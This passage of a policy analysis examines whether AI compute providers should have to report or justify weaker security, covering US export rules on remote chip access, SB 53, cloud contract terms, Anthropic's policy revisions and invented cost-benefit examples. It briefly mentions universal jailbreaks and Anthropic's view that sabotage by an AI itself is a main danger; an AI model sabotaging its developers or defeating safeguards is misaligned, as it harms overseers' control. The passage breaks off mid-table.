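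This could cover security policies, because some applications have to describe them. In January 2026, for instance, the Bureau began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. One condition was that the buyer had sufficient security procedures.

The duty to report falls on whoever made the statement. If a chip company's application states that a foreign cloud provider checks who owns each customer, and the provider later stops checking, the chip company must report this once it finds out. The cloud provider has no duty under this clause unless it made a statement of its own. The chip company has little reason to keep asking about the checks after it delivers the chips, unless the license requires it to.

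In the Persian Gulf, the US has moved from licensing individual shipments toward approving companies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, reported that from July the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies, including the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and the US firms Amazon, Apple and xAI, could get advanced chips without a license. The November rule kept a similar arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, it requires a license for the Emirates unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities.

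Later changes to a company's security matter more when the government approves the company once, because it no longer reviews each shipment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these approvals or the earlier licenses require notice of security changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules keep information about license applications confidential unless a senior official agrees to release it. The condition that did become public concerned investment rather than security. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes reports that licenses for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates required a dollar of investment in US AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home.

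The same article covers a draft rule from early 2026 that would have tied scrutiny to cluster size. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a fast route to approval. Medium-sized buyers would have had to disclose how they used their infrastructure and allow US officials to inspect it. An organization with 200,000 chips or more in one country would probably have needed a deal between governments. The department withdrew the draft in March. Officials could have found weaker security through inspections even without a duty to report it, but only at the sites they chose to visit.

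### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest US rule deals with customers who use chips without owning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which applies while the Bureau collects comments. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that supplies a large amount of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

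The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800 units:

$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

That is far less than the largest AI clusters contain. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips among several sites.

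The rule also applies to chips that are already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data center abroad later begins to supply restricted customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must get the Bureau's authorization. For data centers that already do so, Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) advises companies to determine whether their existing operations need authorization within 90 days.

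This rule requires prior approval for a change in who gets the computing, but not for a change in how the provider checks its customers. Suppose a data center in Norway knowingly rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies, about 11.1 million units in all, and then stops asking new customers who owns them. The threshold rule doesn't require it to report the dropped check. A company with a hidden Chinese parent then rents 100 more chips. The total rises to about 12.6 million units, so the operator now needs authorization, but it no longer runs the check that would have revealed the Chinese parent.

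A compute provider can't safely rely on not knowing who owns its customers. Under US export rules, a deliberate effort to avoid the facts is treated as evidence of knowledge, and a decision to stop asking about ownership could count as such an effort. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep their checks, but if one drops them, officials might find out only after investigating a suspicious customer.

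Chip suppliers also put pressure on data centers. Before shipping, they have to obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know that the shipment needs a license, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Either way, a data center that wants more chips has to show its supplier how it checks customers. The pressure is weaker on a data center that already has all the chips it needs.

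Providers must check more than a customer's name. Holland & Knight note that the rule can apply to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. To notice this, a provider would need to know something about its customer's work for others. The Bureau exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, if the company files an online report.

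The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The Bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to such services. An opponent could argue that the Bureau would not have needed the bill if it already had the power. The bill had not become law when the rule came out, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

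The rule covers exports to data centers abroad and transfers between companies there. A US cloud provider that rents out chips in Virginia is not exporting them, so neither the threshold nor the duty to inform suppliers applies to it. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered that provider, but it remains dormant.

### Rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most capable AI models, whether they own their chips or rent them. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

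If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, whether the change makes the framework stricter or looser. Few of the other rules require a company to explain why it changed a security policy, and none requires a public explanation. The developer may redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, so readers might learn that the section on weights has changed without learning exactly how.

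New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's model closely.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models that sign the code's safety and security chapter write a safety and security framework. They must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, access to each update within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office gets the unredacted text and a log of how and why the framework changed.

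These rules reach a data center when its operator is also a large developer, as Google and Meta are. Even then, they apply only to what the framework contains. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to requiring two people to approve any access to its model weights. If it drops that rule at its own data centers, it has to revise the framework and publish the change. But if it committed only to "strict access controls", it can drop the second approval without having to revise the framework or publish a change.

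SB 53 doesn't require a company that only rents out chips to publish a framework. If a developer rents its cluster from CoreWeave, the developer is responsible for its own framework, but CoreWeave controls the building. If CoreWeave weakens its security, the developer may have to revise the framework, but only if it learns about the change. The law doesn't require CoreWeave to tell the developer.

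### Promises in cloud contracts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft attach terms on data protection to their standard cloud contracts, and each makes a different promise about future security.

Google's contract is the clearest. Google lists its security measures in an appendix and may update them as long as the update does not materially reduce the security of its services. This term forbids some weakenings outright, which neither a notice rule nor an approval rule does. It fits the overall-effectiveness definition of weakening, but it does not specify an attacker or set a numerical threshold for a "material" reduction.

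Microsoft ties its promise to outside standards. It may add standards at any time, but it may drop a listed one, such as ISO 27001 (the main international standard for managing information security), only if the industry has stopped using it and Microsoft adopts its successor, if there is one. Customers can easily check whether Microsoft still has the certificate. But ISO 27001 lets a company choose many of its own controls based on a risk assessment, so Microsoft could drop a control and keep the certificate.

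Amazon promises to maintain the measures listed in an annex, which describes them in general terms. For example, the annex requires barriers around Amazon's buildings and checks at the entrances, but does not specify a number of guards. Amazon could therefore employ fewer guards without breaking its promise, as long as it kept the barriers and checks.

The provider is the first to judge whether a change breaks its promise, and the standard promises do not require it to tell customers how it decided. A customer has to find out about the change before disputing it. Audit reports can help, but they may not compare this year's controls with last year's. A customer who disagrees with the provider can complain, leave or bring a claim. If it brings a claim, a court or arbitrator would have to decide what "material" means.

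Normally, only a party to a contract can sue over it. A startup that buys computing through a reseller may have a contract only with the reseller, which may have promised less than the cloud provider did. Members of the public have no contract. Large AI developers can negotiate stricter terms, including advance notice of changes to their own clusters, but these contracts are usually private.

### The least covered family

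Customer verification is the least covered of the three families, at least for chips located in the United States. EU and UK cybersecurity rules do not address it. The California and EU frameworks cover a developer's own models, not the identity of others who rent chips from the same provider. Cloud contracts are unlikely to require verification either, because customers negotiate over the safety of their own data. A customer might pay extra to protect that data better, but it has little reason to pay for checks on the provider's other customers, and it may not welcome more questions about its own owners.

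Abroad, customer verification has stronger legal backing than the other two families. Under the November rule, a foreign data center needs US approval to supply certain customers on a large enough scale, and it can lose its supply of chips if it checks customers poorly. A company could therefore face detailed questions about the customers of its data center in Norway but none about those of its data center in Virginia, even if it used the same verification policy for both.

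EU rules and cloud contracts both cover physical security, but a provider can remove guards without telling an authority or its customers. The Data Center Validated End-User program would have required notice of a material cut in physical security, and no US rule has replaced it. Cybersecurity has the most coverage, largely because developers' frameworks must address how model weights are protected. Even so, whether a change requires notice depends on whether the developer wrote the control into its framework, and a provider that develops no models has no such framework.

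## Should compute providers have to report or justify weaker security?

The case for a duty to report or justify weaker security rests on five premises:

1. A security failure at a compute provider harms people who have no contract with it.
2. Providers therefore sometimes weaken security when the public would not want them to.
3. Outsiders can't see this in time.
4. An authority that hears of a weakening can judge it and act.
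5. The duty costs less than the harm it prevents.

The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. For example, the duty adds little if customers can already see when a provider weakens its security, and the notices have no practical effect if the authority can't act on them.

### Harm outside the contract

Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's model weights are no more secure than the compute providers that host them. His example is Anthropic, whose Claude weights appear to be stored in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.

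Storing a model's weights with several providers carries more risk of theft than storing them only with the weakest provider. Suppose three providers hold the weights, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5.9%. If one provider weakens its security and its risk rises to 6%, the total rises to about 9.7%, and the other two providers can't prevent that increase.

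If a model is stolen, people who never dealt with the developer or the provider may suffer from what the thief does with it. They may also suffer when a provider accepts a customer it should refuse. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, justified the 2024 customer-verification proposal on these grounds. According to Nover's *Enter the cloud wars*, she wanted to keep China and unwanted private groups from training models on American clouds. Before the proposal, Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* noted that US providers had no official responsibility for how customers used their services, even if a customer was helping a foreign military.

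Anthropic itself made a good argument against this premise in a 2025 version of its safety policy. It considered models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, and argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unrestricted model through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards for anyone who uses it) than through theft of the weights. If so, weak security at a provider adds little danger to the public, and most of the loss falls on the developer, which can negotiate its own protection.

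But the argument applies only to models at a certain level of capability. For more capable models, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry protect weights against theft by states. A developer can also fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. The argument does not address sabotage or barred customers.

### Do providers weaken security against the public interest?

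A provider that bears only part of the harm from weaker security will sometimes gain from a security cut even when the total harm exceeds the savings. If dropping a control saves the provider $2 million and adds $5 million of expected harm, but the provider bears only $1 million of that harm, it comes out $1 million ahead.

However, the incentive alone doesn't show that any provider has acted on it. The best documented case of weakened security at a large cloud provider is Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its consumer signing keys, which led to the theft of email, not model weights. No comparable case at an AI cluster appears to be public. In his post, Habryka questions how well providers protect weights, but he doesn't show that any provider lowered its protection. Since providers rarely publish detailed policies, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

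AI developers do publish commitments, so outsiders can track changes to them. Anthropic's are among the most detailed, and the company has twice relaxed them in ways relevant to security.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Its ASL-3 Security Standard requires strong protection of model weights against most attackers, including organized criminals, corporate spies and employees. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this standard. From that date, it excluded any insider who had ongoing access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision on its page of policy versions.

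Anthropic gave two reasons. It thought that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk of weapons misuse, and that the main danger from models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher was sabotage by the AI itself.

Later the same month, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, a step that Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes as a precaution. Because the company loosened the standard just before having to meet it, people may suspect that it could not meet the old one, though no public evidence proves this.

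Whether the revision was minor depends on how many people it excluded, and the policy gives no number. Habryka had thought it excluded 50 to 100 people. After Anthropic staff told him that the group could include people at the compute providers, he estimated 2,000 to 3,000. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, replied that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka objected that access to the machines was what mattered.

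The change only shortened the list of attackers that the company's security measures had to stop, so the company could make it without removing any of those measures. An authority that measured a provider's security against whatever attackers the provider named would have found no weakening.

In **February 2026**, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development or release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but the new one dropped this. It also made protection at RAND's Security Level 4 a recommendation for the industry instead of one of Anthropic's own commitments. That level is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state-backed groups.

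In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to provide the highest levels of protection alone. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter, policy director at the AI evaluation group METR, thought the company had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

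Other critics cared more about the broken expectation. In a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another thought people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had expected major changes from the start and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

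Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were fairly negative about the policy rewrite at first but became more positive. They preferred an honest change to a commitment the company wouldn't keep, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own protections.

These episodes support the premise only moderately. In them, a company with unusually public commitments relaxed those commitments when they became hard to meet, and judged for itself that the change was reasonable. But compute providers face different pressures, because they compete partly on security, while developers race each other to release models. The 2026 rewrite mostly lowered promises about the future, so its closest equivalent at a provider would be cancelling a planned upgrade. The 2025 change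 is closer to the kind of weakening a reporting duty would be meant to catch.

### Customers, insurers and auditors as substitutes

A new legal duty to report or justify weaker security would be unnecessary if someone else were already monitoring providers' security. Large customers are the most obvious candidates, since they have a reason to check and spend enough to insist on it.

Habryka thinks that even Anthropic, one of the largest compute customers, is unlikely to have access to cameras in its providers' data centers or to tamper-proof entry records. If it did have access, he argues, it would still struggle to confirm that the cameras and records covered the right machines. He is guessing from outside the company, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that it extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment it uses, but that he couldn't discuss particular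 partners. His answer may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it. A startup that rents a few racks would have much less information about its provider's security than Anthropic does.

Insurers that cover a provider's losses from a breach could demand notice of weaker security as a condition of cover, and they could keep that information from attackers. They have money at stake, but only in the losses they have agreed to pay. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one. Harm to national security would probably not lead to a claim at all. A company that builds clusters for itself may also be rich enough to do without insurance.

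Private auditors can inspect the building, which solves much of the customers' problem. But if they visit once a year, a drop in security stays hidden for six months on average. The provider also chooses and pays the auditor.

The shortage of auditors is another limit. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that it can't yet arrange broader outside review of its risk reports because no well-established organizations exist to do it. They respond that a promise to hire such organizations would help create them. For now, an outside party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress. A compute provider could buy the same kind of review and pass it after seriously weakening its security, as long as it followed its procedures for approving the change.

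Publishing every change does not guarantee that outsiders will notice it. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting an earlier promise about ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards. The newsletter later clarified that the company's version page did not highlight the change to this promise, but a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it.

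In the March 2025 entry, for example, Anthropic announced a new commitment to reconsider the danger thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Anyone who read just this summary would not have learned that the company had also decided not to keep an older commitment, which was to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic explained that decision only in the log at the back of the policy itself.

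So these substitutes only partly replace government rules. A large customer with a good contract may not need the state's help to protect its own files. But no one on the list both learns of changes early and has a reason to care about harm to third parties.

### What an authority could do with a notice

Outside government cloud contracts, no US agency has the job of reading notices about weaker security at domestic data centers, so there is no existing staff whose capacity can be assessed. The Commerce Department is the most likely to get this job, because the 2024 proposal would have sent it notices about customer verification. The department assumed 500 notifications a year at 20 hours each, which comes to 10,000 hours, or the work of five to six full-time officials.

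Finding officials with the right knowledge may be harder than paying for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal, is the Commerce Department's export control agency. It could probably judge a change to ownership checks, but judging a change to firmware or guard patrols requires different expertise. NIST, also part of the department, has more of the technical expertise, but it writes standards and does not regulate companies. The former program for approved data centers abroad avoided this problem by requiring outside assessors and a committee of four departments.

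Jordan Schneider questioned the Bureau's speed when the proposal came out. In a postscript to Fist's article, he asked why the government had needed 480 days to address cloud access after restricting chip exports in October 2022. He wondered whether the delay came from getting agencies to agree or just from writing a 66-page rule, and whether the Bureau needed new legal powers as well as more funding. The proposal's strongest powers would also have taken effect slowly. Fist explains that the department could have ordered providers to cut off certain foreign customers, but providers would have had up to 180 days to comply.

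Allison and Triolo thought it unclear whether the data that providers collected would let policymakers determine the risks or decide how to respond. Customers would report some of it themselves, such as their history of breaches. Allison and Triolo also raised the legal basis, an emergency powers law from the 1970s, and the worry that overusing it could lead to a court challenge.

The best reply is that a duty to explain can change decisions before any official reads the explanation. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when staff later considered changing the filters that block dangerous requests, or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk, but still left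 the company flexible.

This evidence comes from one insider and concerns safeguards against misuse rather than physical security or access controls. The staff also expected a public audience, and a confidential notice to an office known to be overwhelmed would probably not have the same effect. An authority could preserve some of that effect by reviewing some notices much more closely than others. With the same 10,000 hours, officials could spend two hours on each of 500 notices and another 180 hours on each of 50 chosen partly at random. Providers would not know in advance whether their explanations would get the closer review.

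Karnofsky also describes feeling enormous pressure in the opposite direction, to find that models had not crossed the old policy's higher danger thresholds. A finding that one had would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. A provider that needs approval for every weakening of security would be under similar pressure to classify changes as harmless. If providers classify their own changes, a rule that requires only notice and an explanation may therefore reveal more weakenings than one that requires approval.

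### What the duty would cost

The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* described a backlash against customer verification from executives at Amazon and other firms while the plan was still part of a national strategy. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned clients in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the 2024 proposal was "potentially burdensome". They pointed out that its broad definition of cloud services included domain name services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users. A duty limited to large AI clusters would avoid much of that burden.

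Two other drawbacks matter less for security notices than for customer verification. Fist asked whether a French AI company would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, tracking what kind of model it was training. He also noted that customers could in many cases switch to foreign clouds, and the US would then lose its view of them and its leverage. Those worries were about reporting customers' work and cutting customers off. A notice that a provider has changed its guard patrols doesn't reveal anything about a customer's model, and customers may prefer a provider that has to give such notices.

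Whether the duty is worth its cost depends on four quantities, none of which anyone knows well:

$$\text{yearly benefit} = n \times r \times \Delta p \times H$$

Here $n$ is the number of weakenings a year, $r$ is the share that providers reverse or repair because of the duty, $\Delta p$ is how much each of those would have raised the yearly chance of a disaster, and $H$ is the harm a disaster does to outsiders. Suppose there are 40 weakenings a year and the duty gets providers to reverse or repair a quarter of them. If each of those 10 would have added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a theft that costs outsiders $200 million, the benefit is $20 million a year. The duty is then worth having if it costs the industry and the government $10 million a year. If providers reverse or repair only one weakening in 20, the benefit drops to $4 million, which is less than the duty costs.

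These figures are invented, and $H$ could easily be a hundred times larger for a very capable model, but the calculation still shows how much the result depends on $r$. If the authority can't judge or influence changes, $r$ is small, and the rule's costs exceed its benefits even if providers often weaken their security.

### The ratchet effect

The formula leaves out a drawback that may be larger than the paperwork. If every control is hard to remove once adopted, a provider has a reason to adopt fewer. This is called the ratchet effect, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction.

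Suppose a provider is considering a new system for spotting dishonest staff. A trial costs $1 million. There is a 30% chance that the system works well and is worth $5 million, and a 70% chance that it is useless. The trial is worth $0.5 million on average, so the provider goes ahead. Now let $R$ be the cost, in millions of dollars, of getting rid of a useless control:

$$0.3 \times 5 - 1 - 0.7R = 0.5 - 0.7R$$

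If removal requires a long application for approval that costs $1 million, the trial loses $200,000 on average and the provider drops the idea. If it requires a short notice that costs $50,000, the trial is still worth $465,000. The trial breaks even when removal costs about $714,000. A ratchet is therefore a much stronger objection to prior approval than to notice, unless a notice damages the provider's reputation so much that it costs as much as an application.

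No law stopped Anthropic from loosening its policy, and the main constraint was the risk to its reputation. Karnofsky writes that he had thought of the first version as a draft to improve on, and was frustrated that many people saw any less binding revision as dishonorable. He would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected this. He thinks it should be hard for a company to drop a good policy without a good reason, but that other revisions shouldn't meet the same resistance.

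He was defending a change he had led, and describing what he would have done, not what he did. The commitments he found too rigid were also far larger than a single control at a data center. But the mechanism he describes is plausible, and some loosening is harmless or even useful. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of model tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed, then extended the interval to six months. A critic could say the company relaxed the rule because it had failed to meet it. The company argued that the short interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

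Karnofsky believes the ambitious early version of the policy also made Anthropic far better at resisting jailbreaks than it would otherwise have been, because everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal. If companies could drop promises without embarrassment, the promises would probably achieve less. A reporting rule involves the same trade-off, since the discomfort of reporting discourages useful experiments as well as bad cuts to security.

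One way to avoid the ratchet is to protect only the legal minimum. A provider could then add controls above the minimum and remove them later without telling anyone. US nuclear plants have roughly this freedom, since a plant with more guards than required may return to the required number without approval.

For compute providers, limiting the duty to changes that fall below the legal minimum would remove the ratchet, but also most of the duty. Such changes are already illegal, so providers would mainly be reporting their own violations. Changes above the minimum would stay hidden, and the providers with the strongest security operate above it. If the minimum were RAND's Security Level 2, a provider at Level 3 could stop requiring several people to approve sensitive access without telling anyone outside the company. The limit works well only if the minimum is close to the level of security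 the public needs, and most AI compute in the United States has no legal minimum.

A narrower fix would be to exempt trials. A provider could label a control as experimental when adopting it and remove it freely within, say, a year. In the example above, the provider would have removed the useless system before any duty applied. Providers would have an incentive to label every new control experimental, but each exemption would end after the trial period.

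### A fixed minimum standard instead

Lawmakers could also set a demanding minimum standard instead of a reporting duty, and let providers change their security freely as long as they meet it. The law would then regulate the level of security directly. Nobody would have to argue about whether a change counts as a weakening, and there would be no notices for attackers to learn from. An inspector who finds a data center below the standard can act on that alone, whether its security declined recently or was always poor.

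Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is similar. The company commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and treats stronger ones as recommendations or as non-binding public goals. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, reserving the right to lower it if competitors did not match it, and now starts lower and goes higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards prove more effective, at comparable cost. A legal minimum does not push companies to exceed it in this way unless lawmakers add a provision that does.

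A minimum standard written as a list of controls would also soon be out of date. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, it replaced detailed lists of safeguards with broader descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve, so that it could adapt as its understanding improved. It later revised version 3.0 of the policy three times in about three months, whereas the US government took 480 days just to propose its cloud rule. The standard could instead specify an outcome, but the provider would then judge whether it complied.

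Any list of security measures also leads companies to spend more on the measures it names. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, led it to neglect the many small, "unsexy" improvements that help against a wide range of attacks. A legal minimum, or a reporting duty that covered only certain controls, could distort spending in the same way.

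If a government could adopt only one of the two rules, the minimum would probably be a better choice than the reporting duty. Without a minimum, an authority that learns a provider has weakened its security has no agreed standard for deciding whether that security is still acceptable. With a minimum in force, reports need only show when providers above it are moving toward it. That information also helps the authority decide whether the minimum is too low.

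Misconfiguration strengthens the case for a minimum security standard. A storage system left open to the internet by mistake can expose model weights without any policy change to report. If mistakes cause most breaches, a duty to report policy changes will miss most of the causes. Anthropic's 2024 security plans addressed this risk with internal standards for cloud settings, regular audits and prompt repairs. The plans also included defining all new production systems in code and having the security team review infrastructure changes. A minimum standard can require measures like these, which work whether the error comes from a decision or an accident.

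A reporting rule can still catch decisions that let mistakes last longer. Suppose settings go wrong at random times and each audit finds and fixes every error. With weekly audits, an error lasts three and a half days on average. If the provider switches to quarterly audits, it lasts about 45 days, nearly 13 times as long. The provider could not have reported the individual errors, but it could have reported the new audit schedule. To find out how often this happens, investigators would have to ask when the provider last changed how often it audited, as well as which setting was wrong.

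## Matching the duty to the change

A law could let a compute provider weaken a control without reporting it, require notice afterwards or in advance, or require prior approval. Stricter duties usually cost more, so the choice should depend on how much harm a change might do and how much of that harm an authority could prevent. Prior approval is worth requiring when

$$p \times c \times H > D + R$$

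Here $p$ is the chance that the change is harmful, $c$ is the chance that a review catches a harmful change, $H$ is the average harm from a harmful change, $D$ is the cost of delay and $R$ is the cost of the review. The average includes cases where nobody exploits the change. If a harmful change has a 5% chance of leading to a $2 billion theft, $H$ is $100 million.

### Two changes with invented numbers

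Suppose a provider wants to stop requiring two people to approve access to stored model weights. There is a 20% chance that this is harmful, a review would catch half of such cases, and the harm is $100 million:

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times \$100\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million}$$

Delay and review together cost $1 million, which is less than the harm approval is expected to prevent, so approval is worth requiring. An error in one input would remove the benefit only if the estimate were ten times too high, meaning that the true chance of harm was 2%, the true catch rate 5%, or the true harm $10 million. Overestimating all three by a factor of about 2.2 would also remove it.

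Now suppose the provider wants to replace its camera supplier:

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$5\text{ million} = \$25{,}000$$

Approval is not worth requiring, because delay and review cost $200,000 and even a perfect review would prevent only $50,000 of expected harm. Approval would be worth requiring if the chance of harm rose to 8% or the harm rose to $40 million. An 8% chance might be realistic if the new cameras sent their footage to servers in a hostile country.

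The harm estimate, $H$, is the weakest input. An authority can measure its catch rate by adding known bad proposals to those it reviews, and it can learn something about $p$ from how earlier changes turned out. $H$ has no upper limit, and it depends on how capable the model is, who might attack and what they would do with a stolen copy. If plausible estimates run from $1 million to $10 billion, the benefit in the first example runs from $100,000 to $1 billion. But the authority only has to judge whether the harm is above the break-even point of $10 million, which is easier than picking a figure.

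### Evidence on how well reviews work

Financial firms provide some evidence on the other two inputs. *Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analyzed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their computer systems in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classed as major. Firms relied on internal boards to check major changes, but these boards approved over 90% of the changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

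DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research program on software delivery, is more critical of formal review by people outside the team, and reports no evidence that it is associated with fewer failed changes. Such reviews also slow teams down, and the teams then release larger batches of changes less often, which tends to make failures more likely. If that is right, $D$ should include some added risk as well as lost time.

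Both sources cover reviews inside companies, mostly of changes that might break something by accident. Reviewers may do better with security policies, because the removal of two-person approval is easier to spot in a written proposal than a software bug. A review that approves most proposals may still be useful, because teams may drop or improve bad proposals before submitting them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models through approvals, suggests that even a weak review based only on a company's own records could lead the company to test more. The formula leaves out this benefit unless $c$ also counts the harmful changes that a provider never proposes.

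### When notice is enough

The calculation for advance notice replaces the catch rate with the chance that whoever receives the notice acts before the harm occurs. If that chance is 20% for the two-person rule and notice costs $100,000, notice prevents $4 million of harm, for a net benefit of $3.9 million, compared with $9 million for approval. Approval is the better choice as long as reviewers catch at least a quarter of harmful changes. If they catch fewer, approval may still be worth more than it costs, but notice has the larger net benefit.

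Notice after a change may be enough if the authority can undo the damage. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that learns an activity's true effect only by letting it go ahead. The paper shows that, if the company would go ahead anyway, the regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain threshold.

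Suppose a change has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case it gains society $2 million a year, and a 20% chance of costing society $10 million a year. On average it loses $0.4 million a year. The authority can let it run for a year and then reverse it, at a cost of $k$ million, if it proves harmful. If it proves harmless, it runs for three more years. The expected value of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

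$$-0.4 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 2 - 0.2k = 4.4 - 0.2k$$

The authority should therefore allow the change if reversing it would cost less than $22 million, even though the change loses money on average in its first year.

A provider that loosens its identity checks can later recheck the new accounts and close the bad ones, so $k$ is small. A provider that drops two-person approval can restore it in an afternoon, but it can't recall weights stolen in the meantime. That lasting loss counts toward $k$, so there is a strong case for requiring approval before the change.

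Waiting may work less well for security than it does in the model, where the effect of an activity becomes known once it is under way. A weakened control can look fine for years until somebody exploits it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that a company may deliberately make an activity more expensive to undo. A provider could do this by signing a ten-year contract with a camera company before telling anyone that it had dismissed its guards.

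### Six changes at one provider

Suppose a provider that rents two large clusters to AI developers plans six changes. Approval would prevent 50% of the expected harm ($p \times H$), advance notice 20% and notice afterwards 5%. For the passport check change, advance notice would prevent 35% and notice afterwards 30%, because the provider can close bad accounts later. The amounts are invented and in thousands of dollars. Each of the last three columns shows the harm prevented minus the cost of the duty.

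| Change | Expected harm | Prior approval | Advance notice | Notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End two-person approval for stored weights | 20,000 | 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 | 4,000 − 100 = 3,900 | 1,000 − 10 = 990 |
| Replace encryption keys every 30 days, not 90 | 10 | 5 − 200 = −195 | 2 − 20 = −18 | 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 |
| Replace night guards with cameras | 2,000 | 1,000 − 800 = 200 | 400 − 50 = 350 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
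| Change camera supplier | 50 | 25 − 200 = −175 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 |
| Rely on resellers' identity checks | 6,000 | 3,000 − 500 = 2,500 | 1,200 − 50 = 1,150 | 300 − 10 = 290 |
| Accept passport scans instead of live video | 200 | 100 − 250 = −150 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 |

The best duty is the one with the highest result, or no report if every result is negative.

| Policy family | Change | Duty | Timing | Reason |
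|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | End two-person approval | Prior approval | No change until the authority agrees | Nobody can recall stolen weights |
| Cybersecurity | Replace keys more often | No report | Start at once | The change improves security, and waiting would keep old keys in use |
| Physical security | Replace night guards | Advance notice | 30 days before | Customers can add protection, and a longer wait means paying for guards and cameras |
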